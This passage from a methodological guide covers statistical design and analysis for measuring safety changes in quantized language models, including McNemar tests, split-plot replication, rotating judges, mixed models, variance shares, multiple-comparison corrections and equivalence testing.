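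*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) prints both discordant counts for every comparison, so readers can recompute each test. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) also gives these counts, for a 7-billion-parameter model on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. From 8 to 4 bits, the model lost 4 tasks and gained 8, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.39). From 8 to 2 bits, it lost 21 and gained 1. The test included ten pairs of twin tasks, which are not independent evidence. With those pairs excluded, the model still lost 16 tasks from 3 to 2 bits and gained none.

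The 362 prompts on which the models agree don't affect the result of McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts whose results are unlikely to change. But this inflates the measured effect. Dropping 200 of the 362 would double the rise in the example from 4.5 to 9 pp. A trimmed set can still be used to detect a change, but its estimate of the size doesn't apply to the original prompts.

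The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the two models are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. A quantized model and its original are more similar. Kübler and colleagues give typical figures of 50% accuracy and 10% changed answers, at which pairing reduces the variance to about a fifth.

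Averaging results over several replies to each prompt can help further if the model samples its replies at random. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 percentage points to be told apart without pairing or averaging. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging reduces only the randomness in the replies, so a team still needs enough prompts to represent the requests it cares about.

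### Blocks with more than two builds

The same idea works for interactions. If a team translates each request into Korean, the English and Korean versions belong to one block. For each request, the team can calculate the change from 16 to 4 bits in Korean and subtract the same change in English. The average of these differences over all requests is the interaction, expressed as a full difference. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of requests.

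Each request then contributes one value, however many cells it appears in. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) likewise resamples whole queries to calculate confidence intervals, because resampling single rows would treat related results as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared exam questions. The F statistic, which compares the variation between models with the random error, was 2.90 when the analysis ignored question identity and 4.45 when it treated questions as blocks. The blocks have to be fine enough, because grouping the questions only by subject left the standard error of a difference between two models at 1.57 pp, almost the same as without pairing. Adding the individual questions as blocks lowered it to 1.30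 pp.

Blocks can also lose members during a study. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues were testing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* when OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning. The researchers dropped the ten prompts about political persuasion and continued with the other 430. In such cases, a paired comparison should use only the prompts that every build answered.

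### Why changed labels are not enough

Some audits report the *flip rate*, the share of labels that change between two builds. Kaya's results for Llama showed that many labels can change while the overall rate stays the same. A flip rate is also hard to interpret because labels can change between runs of the same build. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a medical agent the same cases ten times without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs.

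They also showed that a real effect adds very little to the flip rate. If the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt is p under one condition and q under another, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first two terms on the right add up to the model's average self-disagreement rate. If quantization raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.4, the expected flip rate is 46%, only 1 point above the 45% expected from self-disagreement. A flip rate no higher than the model's usual self-disagreement is therefore weak evidence that quantization is harmless.

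McNemar's test avoids the problem by using the direction of the changes. It works with a single reply per prompt and build, but it can miss effects that cancel out, as might happen if quantization makes a model more compliant about fraud and less compliant about weapons. Testing each category separately would reveal these effects, but each test would have fewer prompts.

### Builds, replies and labels

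Pairing makes the comparison between two particular builds more precise. To draw conclusions about 4-bit quantization in general, a team also has to consider where in the experiment each factor acts.

| Layer | Factors set at this layer | Number in the running example | A new replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Bit-width, calibration data, model size | 8 builds | Another build |
| Reply | Language, prompt | 6,400 replies | Another prompt or reply |
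| Label | Judge | 12,800 labels | Another judge or judgment |

The counts are based on 400 requests in two languages, with two judges labeling every stored reply. The experiment produces 12,800 labels but has only four builds at each bit-width.

Statisticians call this structure a *split-plot* design. In farming, a researcher may have to irrigate a whole field in one way but can spread different fertilizers on parts of it. The field is a *whole plot* and its parts are *subplots*. *How to analyze a split plot experiment* gives an example with six wooden boards. The experimenter applies one of two pretreatments to each board, then cuts it into four pieces and applies a different stain to each. The experiment has 24 pieces, but only three boards for each pretreatment. Counting the pieces as 12 replicates per pretreatment would ignore that pieces of the same board resemble each other.

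An analyst must therefore compare each effect with the random variation at its own layer. Penn State gives the expected values used in these tests. For a whole-plot factor, the comparison includes the variation between whole plots, so measuring more subplots cannot make up for missing whole plots. In the running example, testing the effect of bit-width requires an error estimate based on differences between builds made with the same settings, because the spread among replies from one build is usually too small to serve as that estimate.

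Factors at the lower layers are easier to measure. Each build answers in both English and Korean, so a build that happens to be unusually compliant affects both languages, and much of the excess compliance cancels in the difference. Much of it also cancels in the interaction between bit-width and language, although a quirk that affects only one language does not. The interaction estimate can therefore be more precise than the estimate of bit-width's main effect.

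### What counts as a replication

Testing 1,000 prompts on one 4-bit build measures that build 1,000 times but does not replicate 4-bit quantization. Similarly, testing one person's reactions 1,000 times after a hay-fever tablet would show precisely how that person reacts, but very little about other people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that psychological studies of language models exaggerate their sample size when they treat replies from one model version as separate participants, because those replies share the same parameters and training.

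Suppose a team compares 4-bit builds with their common original. The builds use different calibration samples, and their true harmful-compliance rates differ by a standard deviation of s. With r builds and n prompts in total, the variance of the estimated average change is roughly

s²/r + v/n,

where v is the paired variance for one prompt, about 0.093 in the McNemar example. If s is 2 pp, the standard errors are:

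| 4-bit builds | Prompts per build | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.2 pp |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.0 pp |
| 4 | 250 different prompts each | 1.4 pp |

Ten times as many prompts barely improve the estimate, because the first term does not shrink. Four builds with the original number of prompts improve it more. An analyst who had only one build and left out the first term would report a standard error of 1.0 pp for the first row and 0.3 pp for the second.

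The right kind of replicate depends on the claim. To decide whether to release one checkpoint, a team needs only more prompts, because the checkpoint's quirks are part of what the team will release. To claim that GPTQ with generic calibration text harms a certain model, the team needs several builds, each calibrated on a fresh sample of that text. A claim about a fine-tuning method requires new training seeds, the numbers that control the random choices in training. A claim about 4-bit quantization in general requires more models.

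In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) compared generic and task-related calibration text with four seeds on each of six models. They averaged the four seeds within each model, then calculated the uncertainty from the six averages. With one 2-bit method, task-related text raised accuracy by 1.83 percentage points (95% interval 0.91 to 2.75), and all six models improved.

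In their significance test, the number of models limits the strength of the evidence. If the choice of text made no difference, each model's average would be equally likely to rise or fall. Six models have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With five models it is 0.0625, so this test could not give a significant result at the usual 5% level, however many prompts or seeds were used. Treating the six models as independent may also overstate the evidence slightly, since some of them share an architecture or training history.

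### How much repeated runs differ

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Mistral model on two sets of ordinary instructions, repeated each training run with five seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. The largest gap between seeds was in a Llama model trained for four passes through the data, which had a harmful-compliance rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this gap came from randomly sampling the replies at a temperature of 0.7. Fine-tuning raised the average rate in every combination of model and data, so the direction of the effect was reliable. But a team comparing two fine-tuning methods with one run each could easily mistake a 9-point difference between seeds for a difference between methods.

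Other studies found less variation in harmful compliance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds and found standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.5 pp, far too small to explain the 69 pp effect of supervised replay on Mistral. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds differed by at most 2.3 pp in the rate of harmful replies but by up to 8.0 pp in the refusal of harmless requests. An experiment may therefore need more seeds for some measures than for others.

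In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) extended the question to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained two copies of each model with different seeds, which gave 150 models. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the data, but they suggest that repeating only the fine-tuning misses an important source of variation.

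When Chang and colleagues compared two data sets using one model from each, the result reversed the order of the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. Estimating a data set's average from one model gave a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger ones. Few teams could repeat the pretraining of a large model, but teams can test several existing models instead.

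The closest figures for quantization measure accuracy. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points in two models' average accuracy across three calibration samples, and up to 1.7 points on a mathematics test. Safety may vary more. Across Kaya's six builds of Llama with random errors of the same size, the change in harmful compliance had a standard deviation of about 5 pp, although some of that was chance variation among the prompts. A team can estimate the variation in its own study by making two or three extra builds of one cell.

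### Taking turns among judges

Judges can be a factor to study or a nuisance. In the running example the judge is a factor, so both judges should label the same stored replies, which makes each reply a block. If the team wants only a safety score that does not depend on one judge's strictness, it can divide the replies among several judges.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, studied how to divide them. For one model under test, they describe a score as

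score = μ + question + reply + judge + remainder.

Here μ is the average score that a fixed panel of judges would give the model. The other terms are the difficulty of the question, chance variation in the reply, the judge's strictness relative to the panel, and a residual that includes interactions. The judge terms sum to zero across the panel.

If one judge scores every answer, adding more questions does not average out the judge term. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions scored from 1 to 10, Zhu and colleagues found that this term accounted for more than 94% of the variance when each question had one reply and one judge.

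The table compares three ways of allocating B judge calls per question, given K judges and n questions. It omits the variance due to the choice of questions, which is the same for all three. The last column applies the formulas to Llama 3.3 70B with five judges and five calls per question, using the published variances: 0.238 for replies, 0.503 for judges and 1.130 for the remainder.

| Strategy | Variance | Llama 3.3 70B |
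|---|---|---|
| All judges score each of B/K replies | (K·v_reply + v_remainder) / nB | 0.0058 |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of B replies | (v_reply + v_judge + v_remainder) / nB | 0.0047 |
| Judges take turns on B replies (CyclicJudge) | (v_reply + v_remainder) / nB | 0.0034 |

Having every judge score every reply cancels the differences between judges but leaves enough budget for only one reply per question. Choosing judges at random allows five replies per question, but some judges will score more replies than others. Having the judges take turns also allows five, and their differences cancel because each judge scores an equal share.

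Assigning judges in turn rather than at random reduced the variance by 27% to 40%, depending on the model, excluding variance from the choice of questions. The choice of questions adds more variance than the judging does, and when it is included, the published variances imply a reduction of 8% to 14%. The higher range is more relevant when all the models answer the same questions and the team cares only about those questions.

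The effect on rankings was larger. Zhu and colleagues ranked five models repeatedly, using subsets of the data with five calls per question. With a single judge, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. This fell to 33% with random judges, 27% with all judges on each reply and 20% with CyclicJudge. With 50 calls per question, the single-judge rate stayed at about 50%, but CyclicJudge's fell to 0.2%. The panel's top two models were nearly tied, at 8.75 and 8.72 points, which made changes at the top likely. On a mental-health test with clearer differences between models, a single judge changed the top model 20% of the time, and the other three strategies never did at five calls.

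### What taking turns cannot cancel

CyclicJudge cancels each judge's average strictness, but it doesn't cancel differences in how strict a judge is from question to question. For example, a judge may be lenient about copyright and strict about weapons. Zhu and colleagues include this variation in the residual. Making more calls reduces it, but rotating the judges does not remove it.

An interaction between judge and build is more serious for a safety study. Suppose one of five judges scores the original model correctly but misses enough harm in the 4-bit model's damaged replies to lower that model's measured rate by 10 pp. If every judge scores a fifth of each build's replies, the 4-bit model's rate is still 2 pp too low, because rotation only averages the error across the panel. Judges' biases do vary by model. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a Qwen model 1.14 points below the panel's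 average but GPT-5.2 only 0.23 below it. Rotation would not reduce a bias shared by the whole panel, so the team still needs human labels.

### A Latin square for judges

Assigning judges in rotation can also confound judge with build. Suppose a team has three builds and three judges and stores the replies prompt by prompt, always in the order 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit. If a script sends the replies to judges 1, 2 and 3 in turn, judge 1 scores every 16-bit reply, judge 2 every 8-bit reply and judge 3 every 4-bit reply. Workload counts would look balanced because each judge scores the same number of replies. But if every build has a true harm rate of 15%, judge 1 overstates the rate by 3 pp and judge 3 understates it by 3 pp, the measured rates are 18%, 15% and 12%, and quantization would seem to make the model safer. Zhang's supplementary experiment has a less complete form of this confounding.

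A *Latin square* prevents it. The team divides 300 prompts into three random groups and arranges the judges so that each appears once in every row and column:

| | Prompts 1–100 | Prompts 101–200 | Prompts 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
| 8-bit | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 1 |
| 4-bit | Judge 3 | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |

Each build now receives one-third of its labels from each judge, so the errors of +3, 0 and −3 pp cancel and all three builds average 15%. The square is a kind of fractional design that uses only nine of the 27 combinations of build, judge and prompt group, so its main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. For example, if the first group contained all the copyright requests and judge 3 were unusually lenient about copyright, the 4-bit model would look safer than it is. Random grouping makes this imbalance less likely, and Zhu and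 colleagues also shuffle the questions before assigning judges.

For automatic judges, a simpler plan is often better, in which one judge scores all the builds' replies to a given prompt and the judges rotate from prompt to prompt. Each judge's average strictness then cancels in every comparison between builds, and McNemar's test still applies to labels from a single judge. The Latin square is more useful for human annotators, who might remember one build's answer when reading another's answer to the same request.

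### Run order and frozen versions

A balanced design can still fail if conditions change while the experiment runs. If a team tests the 16-bit model on Monday and the 4-bit model on Friday, and the judge's provider updates the judge on Wednesday, the update affects only the 4-bit results. Stat-Ease's *Randomized vs. Split-plot* explains that experimenters randomize the order of runs to protect against such hidden variables. It also notes that some factors, such as the temperature of a kiln that takes hours to cool, are hard to change between runs.

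Large models have a similar problem, because loading a new build for every prompt would waste time. The team can instead divide the prompts into batches and run every build on one batch before starting the next, with the builds in a new random order each time. A gradual change during the study then affects all the builds. The order of labeling is easier to randomize, because the judge reads stored replies and can receive them in any order. Running the original model at the beginning, middle and end of the study helps reveal any drift.

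If the judge, its prompt or the software changes during the experiment, randomization spreads the change across the levels but also adds noise, so it is better to prevent the change. The team should fix the versions of all three and record them with each result. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because a different version of a model had produced them. The team should also save each build's weights, because the training seed may not be enough to recreate it. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed. Across the repeated runs, the models' weaknesses on individual jailbreaks correlated at 0.84, close to the 0.81 for runs with different seeds and well below the 0.985 for models built on the same run.

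Small changes in software or hardware usually have little effect on average scores. When Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice, 1.3% of its scores changed, and using other software or hardware changed 2.4% to 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. But their 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. They attribute the drop to a probable bug in vLLM, the program that ran the model, because the drop was much smaller in another program. Randomizing the run order or freezing the software version would not have prevented this error, because the bug affected only the 4-bit build. Running a sample of prompts through a second program can catch this kind of error.

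## Estimating effects and their uncertainty

The 12,800 labels in the running example come from only 400 requests and eight builds, so they are not independent. A *mixed model* estimates the effects of the factors together with the variation among requests and builds.

### A logistic mixed model for five factors

Each label is either harmful or not, so the model predicts the log-odds of a harmful label. As before, A is bit-width, B calibration data, C language, D model size and E the judge, with levels coded as −1 and +1. If p is the probability of a harmful label,

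log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃C + β₄D + β₅E + β₆AB + … + β₁₅DE + u(request) + v(build).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The log-odds for a typical request and build, averaged over the levels of the factors |
| β₁ to β₅ | Half of each factor's main effect in log-odds |
| β₆ to β₁₅ | Half of each of the ten two-factor interactions, by the contrast formula |
| u(request) | How much more readily models fulfil this request than a typical one |
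| v(build) | How far this build departs from what its settings predict |

The β terms are *fixed effects*, which the model estimates individually. The last two terms are *random effects*. The model assumes the 400 values of u come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates its standard deviation. It does the same for v. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to users with delusions, fits a model of this form to a yes-or-no safety outcome, with a fixed interaction between delusional framing and the phase of the user's distress, and random effects for the user persona and the conversation.

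The running example needs a few more random terms. Both judges label the same stored reply, so each reply should have its own term. A build may also be unusually weak in Korean alone. Unless the model lets the effect of language vary from build to build, it will treat that weakness as evidence about the interaction between bit-width and language, and the interaction's standard error will be too small.

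Eight builds are barely enough to fit even the basic model. Seven of its coefficients describe averages and differences among builds: the constant, the main effects of bit-width, calibration data and model size, and the three interactions between pairs of these factors. That leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the variation between builds, and it also includes the three-way interaction. The software may then report a build variance of zero only because there are too few builds to estimate it. A second build of each kind would leave nine degrees of freedom. Without these repeat builds, the analyst needs an assumption from outside the data, much as Lenth's method does for unrepeated runs.

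### Choosing between fixed and random effects

A factor is usually fixed if the team wants to compare its particular levels, and random if the levels are a sample from a larger set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random because evaluators want conclusions that cover other items and wordings. It treats judge models as fixed because evaluators normally pick them deliberately. The running example has two judges, which is too few to estimate how much judges in general differ, so it has to treat the judge as fixed, and its conclusions apply only to those two judges.

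How to estimate uncertainty across requests depends on whether the claim covers only the requests tested or all requests of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all questions of that kind. The report compares ways of estimating both for 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals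 for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

A team can treat the requests as fixed if it must pass a fixed acceptance test of 400 requests, but it should treat them as random if it wants to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general. Treating them as random only extends the conclusions to requests like those in the sample, so a sample with no requests about weapons can't support conclusions about them.

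A simpler alternative is ordinary logistic regression with *clustered* standard errors, which account for similarity within groups without assuming a normal distribution. *RefusalBench* (2026) clusters by prompt. The method needs many groups, so it works much better with 400 requests as the groups than with eight builds. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of models that use tools, clusters by model and describes its intervals as approximate even with 27 models.

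### Converting log-odds to percentage points

Suppose the model gives the log-odds below for a typical request, and the log-odds for individual requests vary around these values with a standard deviation of 2. The figures are invented and do not include variation between builds.

| Language | Quantity | 8-bit | 4-bit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Log-odds | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| English | Rate for a typical request | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 pp |
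| English | Average rate over requests | 13.0% | 22.5% | 9.5 pp |
| Korean | Log-odds | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Korean | Rate for a typical request | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 pp |
| Korean | Average rate over requests | 22.5% | 35.2% | 12.7 pp |

Converting a log-odds value directly gives the rate for a typical request. The harmful-compliance rate is higher here because it averages over all requests, including a few that the model is very likely to fulfil. Converting the English coefficients directly would give a rise of 7.2 pp, but the rate rises by 9.5 pp.

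To get the correct figure, the analyst predicts the probability for every request with bit-width set to 8, averages the predictions, does the same with bit-width set to 4, and subtracts. An interaction requires four such averages. In the table, the interaction is zero in log-odds, but the rise in probability is 3.2 percentage points larger in Korean. To get an interval, the analyst repeats the calculation with many sets of coefficients drawn from their estimated uncertainty.

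Odds ratios also need converting to rates. In *Lumen-bench*, replacing an "ethical" prompt with a neutral one multiplied the odds of a violation by 11.47 (95% interval 6.54 to 20.10). That ratio would raise a violation rate of 1% to about 10%, and a rate of 20% to about 74%.

Three of the 30 models in the same study never produced a harmful outcome, so no finite coefficient fits them best. Statisticians call this problem *separation*, and it is common with safe models. *Lumen-bench* left the three out of the regression, so its odds ratio describes only the other 27. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) had the opposite problem with two of the behaviors it measured, which were present in so many replies that it set aside their regressions as unstable. In the running example, separation could occur if the larger 8-bit builds refused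 everything in English. A mild penalty on extreme coefficients keeps the estimates finite, but the team should also publish the raw counts, because the estimates then depend heavily on the penalty.

### Effects and variance shares

A mixed model can also divide the variance of the scores among requests, builds and other sources. The fraction associated with differences in one factor is that factor's *variance share* in that particular data set. This is different from an effect, which is the amount by which a change shifts the rate, though authors often discuss the two as if they were interchangeable.

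In this invented example, 8-bit builds fulfil 10% of harmful requests, 4-bit builds 20% and 2-bit builds 70%. The last column gives the share of the variance in individual labels that is due to bit-width.

| Builds in the study | Effect of going from 8 to 4 bits | Share for bit-width |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit, equal numbers of replies | 10 pp | 2% |
| 8-bit and 4-bit, with 90% of replies from 8-bit | 10 pp | 0.9% |
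| 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit, equal numbers of replies | 10 pp | 31% |

Adding a badly damaged 2-bit build makes bit-width look about fifteen times as important, but it does not change the effect of going from 8 to 4 bits. A factor that explains little of the variance can also have a worrying effect, like the scaffold in Gringras's study, which explained 0.5%.

Shares from real experiments change in the same way. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tested models in conversations led by a second model, the auditor, and scored by a third, the judge. The auditor's share was 0.28 and the judge's was 0.25. When they added GPT-5 as both an auditor and a judge, the auditor's share rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18. These are *partial* shares, which compare each factor's variance only with the unexplained variance, so they need not add up to 1. The three original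 shares, including 0.52 for the model under test, add up to 1.05.

Messing gives a more extreme case from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Four prompt wordings together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Including that wording and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

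A factor's share of the variance also depends on the scale. *RefusalBench* found that prompts accounted for 2.2% of the variance in outcomes and that the variance between prompts was 0.405 in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, statisticians usually count the remaining chance variation as π²/3, or 3.29, which would make the prompts' share about 11%.

A variance share does not show what caused a safety loss. If judges account for 40% of the variance in a set of scores, the judge did not necessarily produce 40% of the drop between two builds. If the same judge scored both builds with equal accuracy, it may have produced none of the drop. A share also has no direction, so a team cannot use it to determine whether 4-bit quantization made the model safer or less safe.

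Papers often describe shares of variance in words that suggest causation. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared 16 models' ratings of school lessons with pupils' later progress. They call these shares "attributable" to the choice of model and prompt, which together accounted for 15% of the error. Because much of the remaining variation was common to all the models, they suggest that shared pretraining accounts for much of it. That may be true, but their experiment did not vary pretraining, and difficult transcripts or noisy measures of progress would also produce errors common to every model.

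### Messing's total evaluation error

Variance components are useful for deciding where more data would help. Messing calls this approach *total evaluation error*. It first estimates the components from a small pilot study, then projects the standard error of an average score under other designs. A shortened version of the formula, for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges, is

variance = item/N + judge/M + item×judge/(N·M) + prompt×judge/(V·M) + smaller terms.

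Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain N. The usual standard error leaves out the judge and prompt terms, so more items narrow its interval around the result from one judge with one prompt. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, the usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but contained the reference value only 78% of the time with 2,000.

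The safety application used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and four models' replies to them. Three judge models scored each of the 141 prompt–reply pairs that remained after three refusals were excluded. About 94% of ratings were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly over the few borderline replies. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the interaction between item and judge for another 16.7%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

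The percentages describe the variance of the average, after averaging over judges and prompts. They seem to refer to Messing's full design, with five prompt wordings and three judges. Undoing the averaging gives approximate shares for a test with one wording and one judge:

| Component | Published share | Multiplier | Approximate share with one wording and one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 3 | 33% |
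| Item | 20.8% | 1 | 5% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | 3 | 13% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | 15 | 47% |
| Everything else | 6.3% | 1 (assumed) | 2% |

The interaction between judge and wording then replaces the judge as the largest component. This also helps reconcile Messing's finding that wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% with Zhang's large differences between judge prompts. Zhang's main experiment had one judge, so an effect of wording specific to that judge would have looked like a general effect of wording.

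Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. The rough reconstruction above gives 48%. The full design, which also repeats every judgment eight times, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. Using fewer items and more judges would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost as the original test.

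The 43.8% is very uncertain because it is based on three judges. If judges' average scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With any one judge left out, the combined share of the three judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge produced the result, but three other judges might not agree with it. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

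These standard errors describe the level of a score, which is the more important limit for a factorial study. A judge's average strictness cancels in a difference between two builds, as with CyclicJudge, but the interaction between judge and build remains, and Messing's model does not separate it from other interactions. A team that applied the corrected standard error of a level to a difference between builds could therefore dismiss a real loss of safety.

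### Two interaction shares that can mislead

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) replayed 378 player actions from nine games in which an AI judge sets a target number for an action and a die roll decides whether it succeeds. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did. The study compared two methods of ruling, one in which the judge adjusted a number from a rulebook and one in which it set the number freely. Epstein also ran one of the judges, Opus 5, in two harnesses, a plain request and an agent session. The interaction between method and harness accounted for 0.0% of the variance in the chance of success.

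Yet switching harness changed 5.0% of outcomes when the judge used the rulebook and 14.6% when it didn't. Epstein takes this as a sign that a decomposition of averages can hide an interaction. That can happen, but these results are weak evidence for it. Rerunning the same judge in the same harness changed 2.9% of outcomes with the rulebook and 15.9% without it, so the differences between harnesses are not clearly larger than the judge's own inconsistency.

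The inconsistency itself is better supported. Free rulings changed on a second run 13.0 percentage points more often than rulings based on the rulebook (95% interval 9.5 to 16.4), although the method explained only 4.2% of the variance in the same decomposition. Changes in opposite directions also largely canceled in the totals, as in Kaya's tests. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8.

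Excluding runs can change an effect's share of the variance even more. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how quickly a monitor detects a change in the prompts reaching a safety classifier. The experiment's 800 runs crossed four classifiers with five kinds of change. Leong's analysis of detection time excluded the 106 runs in which the monitor raised an alarm too early or on unchanged prompts. In the remaining 694 runs, the interaction between classifier and kind of change accounted for 18.6% of the variance. When Leong put the excluded runs back in with very long detection times, the share fell to between 2% and 3%.

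Neither figure is a good estimate of the true share. The exclusions were not random, since they removed 23.8% of the runs with adversarial suffixes but at most 15% of the runs with other kinds of change. The replacement values were artificial because they treated the excluded runs as missed detections, when the alarms had come early or in the wrong place. Leong calls the exercise a stress test.

The average detection times are more informative. The monitor took an average of 70 steps to detect paraphrased prompts with the classifier Llama Guard and 28 with DeBERTa. Llama Guard was faster for adversarial suffixes, at 28 steps compared with 37 for DeBERTa. These averages also omit the excluded runs, but they at least show which combinations were slow.

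A team studying quantized models also has to decide how to count incoherent replies. Suppose a build gives 400 replies, of which 100 are harmful, 240 safe and 60 incoherent. Its harmful-compliance rate is 29% if the team drops the incoherent replies, 25% if it counts them as safe and 40% if it counts them as harmful. Reporting each effect under all three rules shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

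### Testing many effects at once

The five-factor model has five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. If none of these effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Testing over-refusal, bias and coherence as well would bring the total to 60 tests, which would produce three false positives on average if there were no real effects.

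*Bonferroni's correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0033 when there are 15. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and finds at least as many effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient. It limits the expected proportion of false findings among the results declared significant. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/15.

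Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.009 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The first two effects are significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and the first three under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg, which is more lenient, is reasonable for choosing which interactions to study next. Holm is better if the team will act on each finding, for instance by withdrawing a build.

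A multiple-comparisons correction accounts only for the tests included in it. Leong applied Holm's method to eight comparisons, and seven remained significant. But Leong chose those eight after seeing the results, and the 20 combinations of classifier and change allow 190 pairwise comparisons. Leong disclosed this choice, which makes the results easier to interpret, but the adjusted p-values are still too small. *Lumen-bench* distinguishes its main tests more clearly. It bases its claims about language on one paired difference per model, corrected for four comparisons, and presents the regression tests as supplementary.

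### Equivalence tests for "no degradation"

Developers often want to claim that compression did no harm. A non-significant difference does not support that claim, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to using McNemar's test as proof that a compressed model matches its original, and recommends *two one-sided tests* (TOST) instead. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change it would consider negligible. One test checks whether the data rule out a rise as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a fall. With each test at the 5% level, the build passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

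Suppose an original model and its 8-bit build answer the same 400 harmful requests. Only the original fulfils 14 of them, and only the 8-bit build fulfils another 16. The fulfilment rate rises by 0.5 pp with a standard error of 1.4 pp, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.86. The 90% interval for the rise runs from −1.8 to +2.8 pp, so the build passes with a margin of 3 pp but not 2 pp, despite the high p-value. With the same rates of disagreement, passing at 2 pp would take about 900 requests.

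"No degradation" is a one-sided claim, so only the upper limit matters for harmful compliance. A two-sided equivalence test would also fail a build that became much safer. The team may still want to know about such a build, since the same change might have made it refuse harmless requests.

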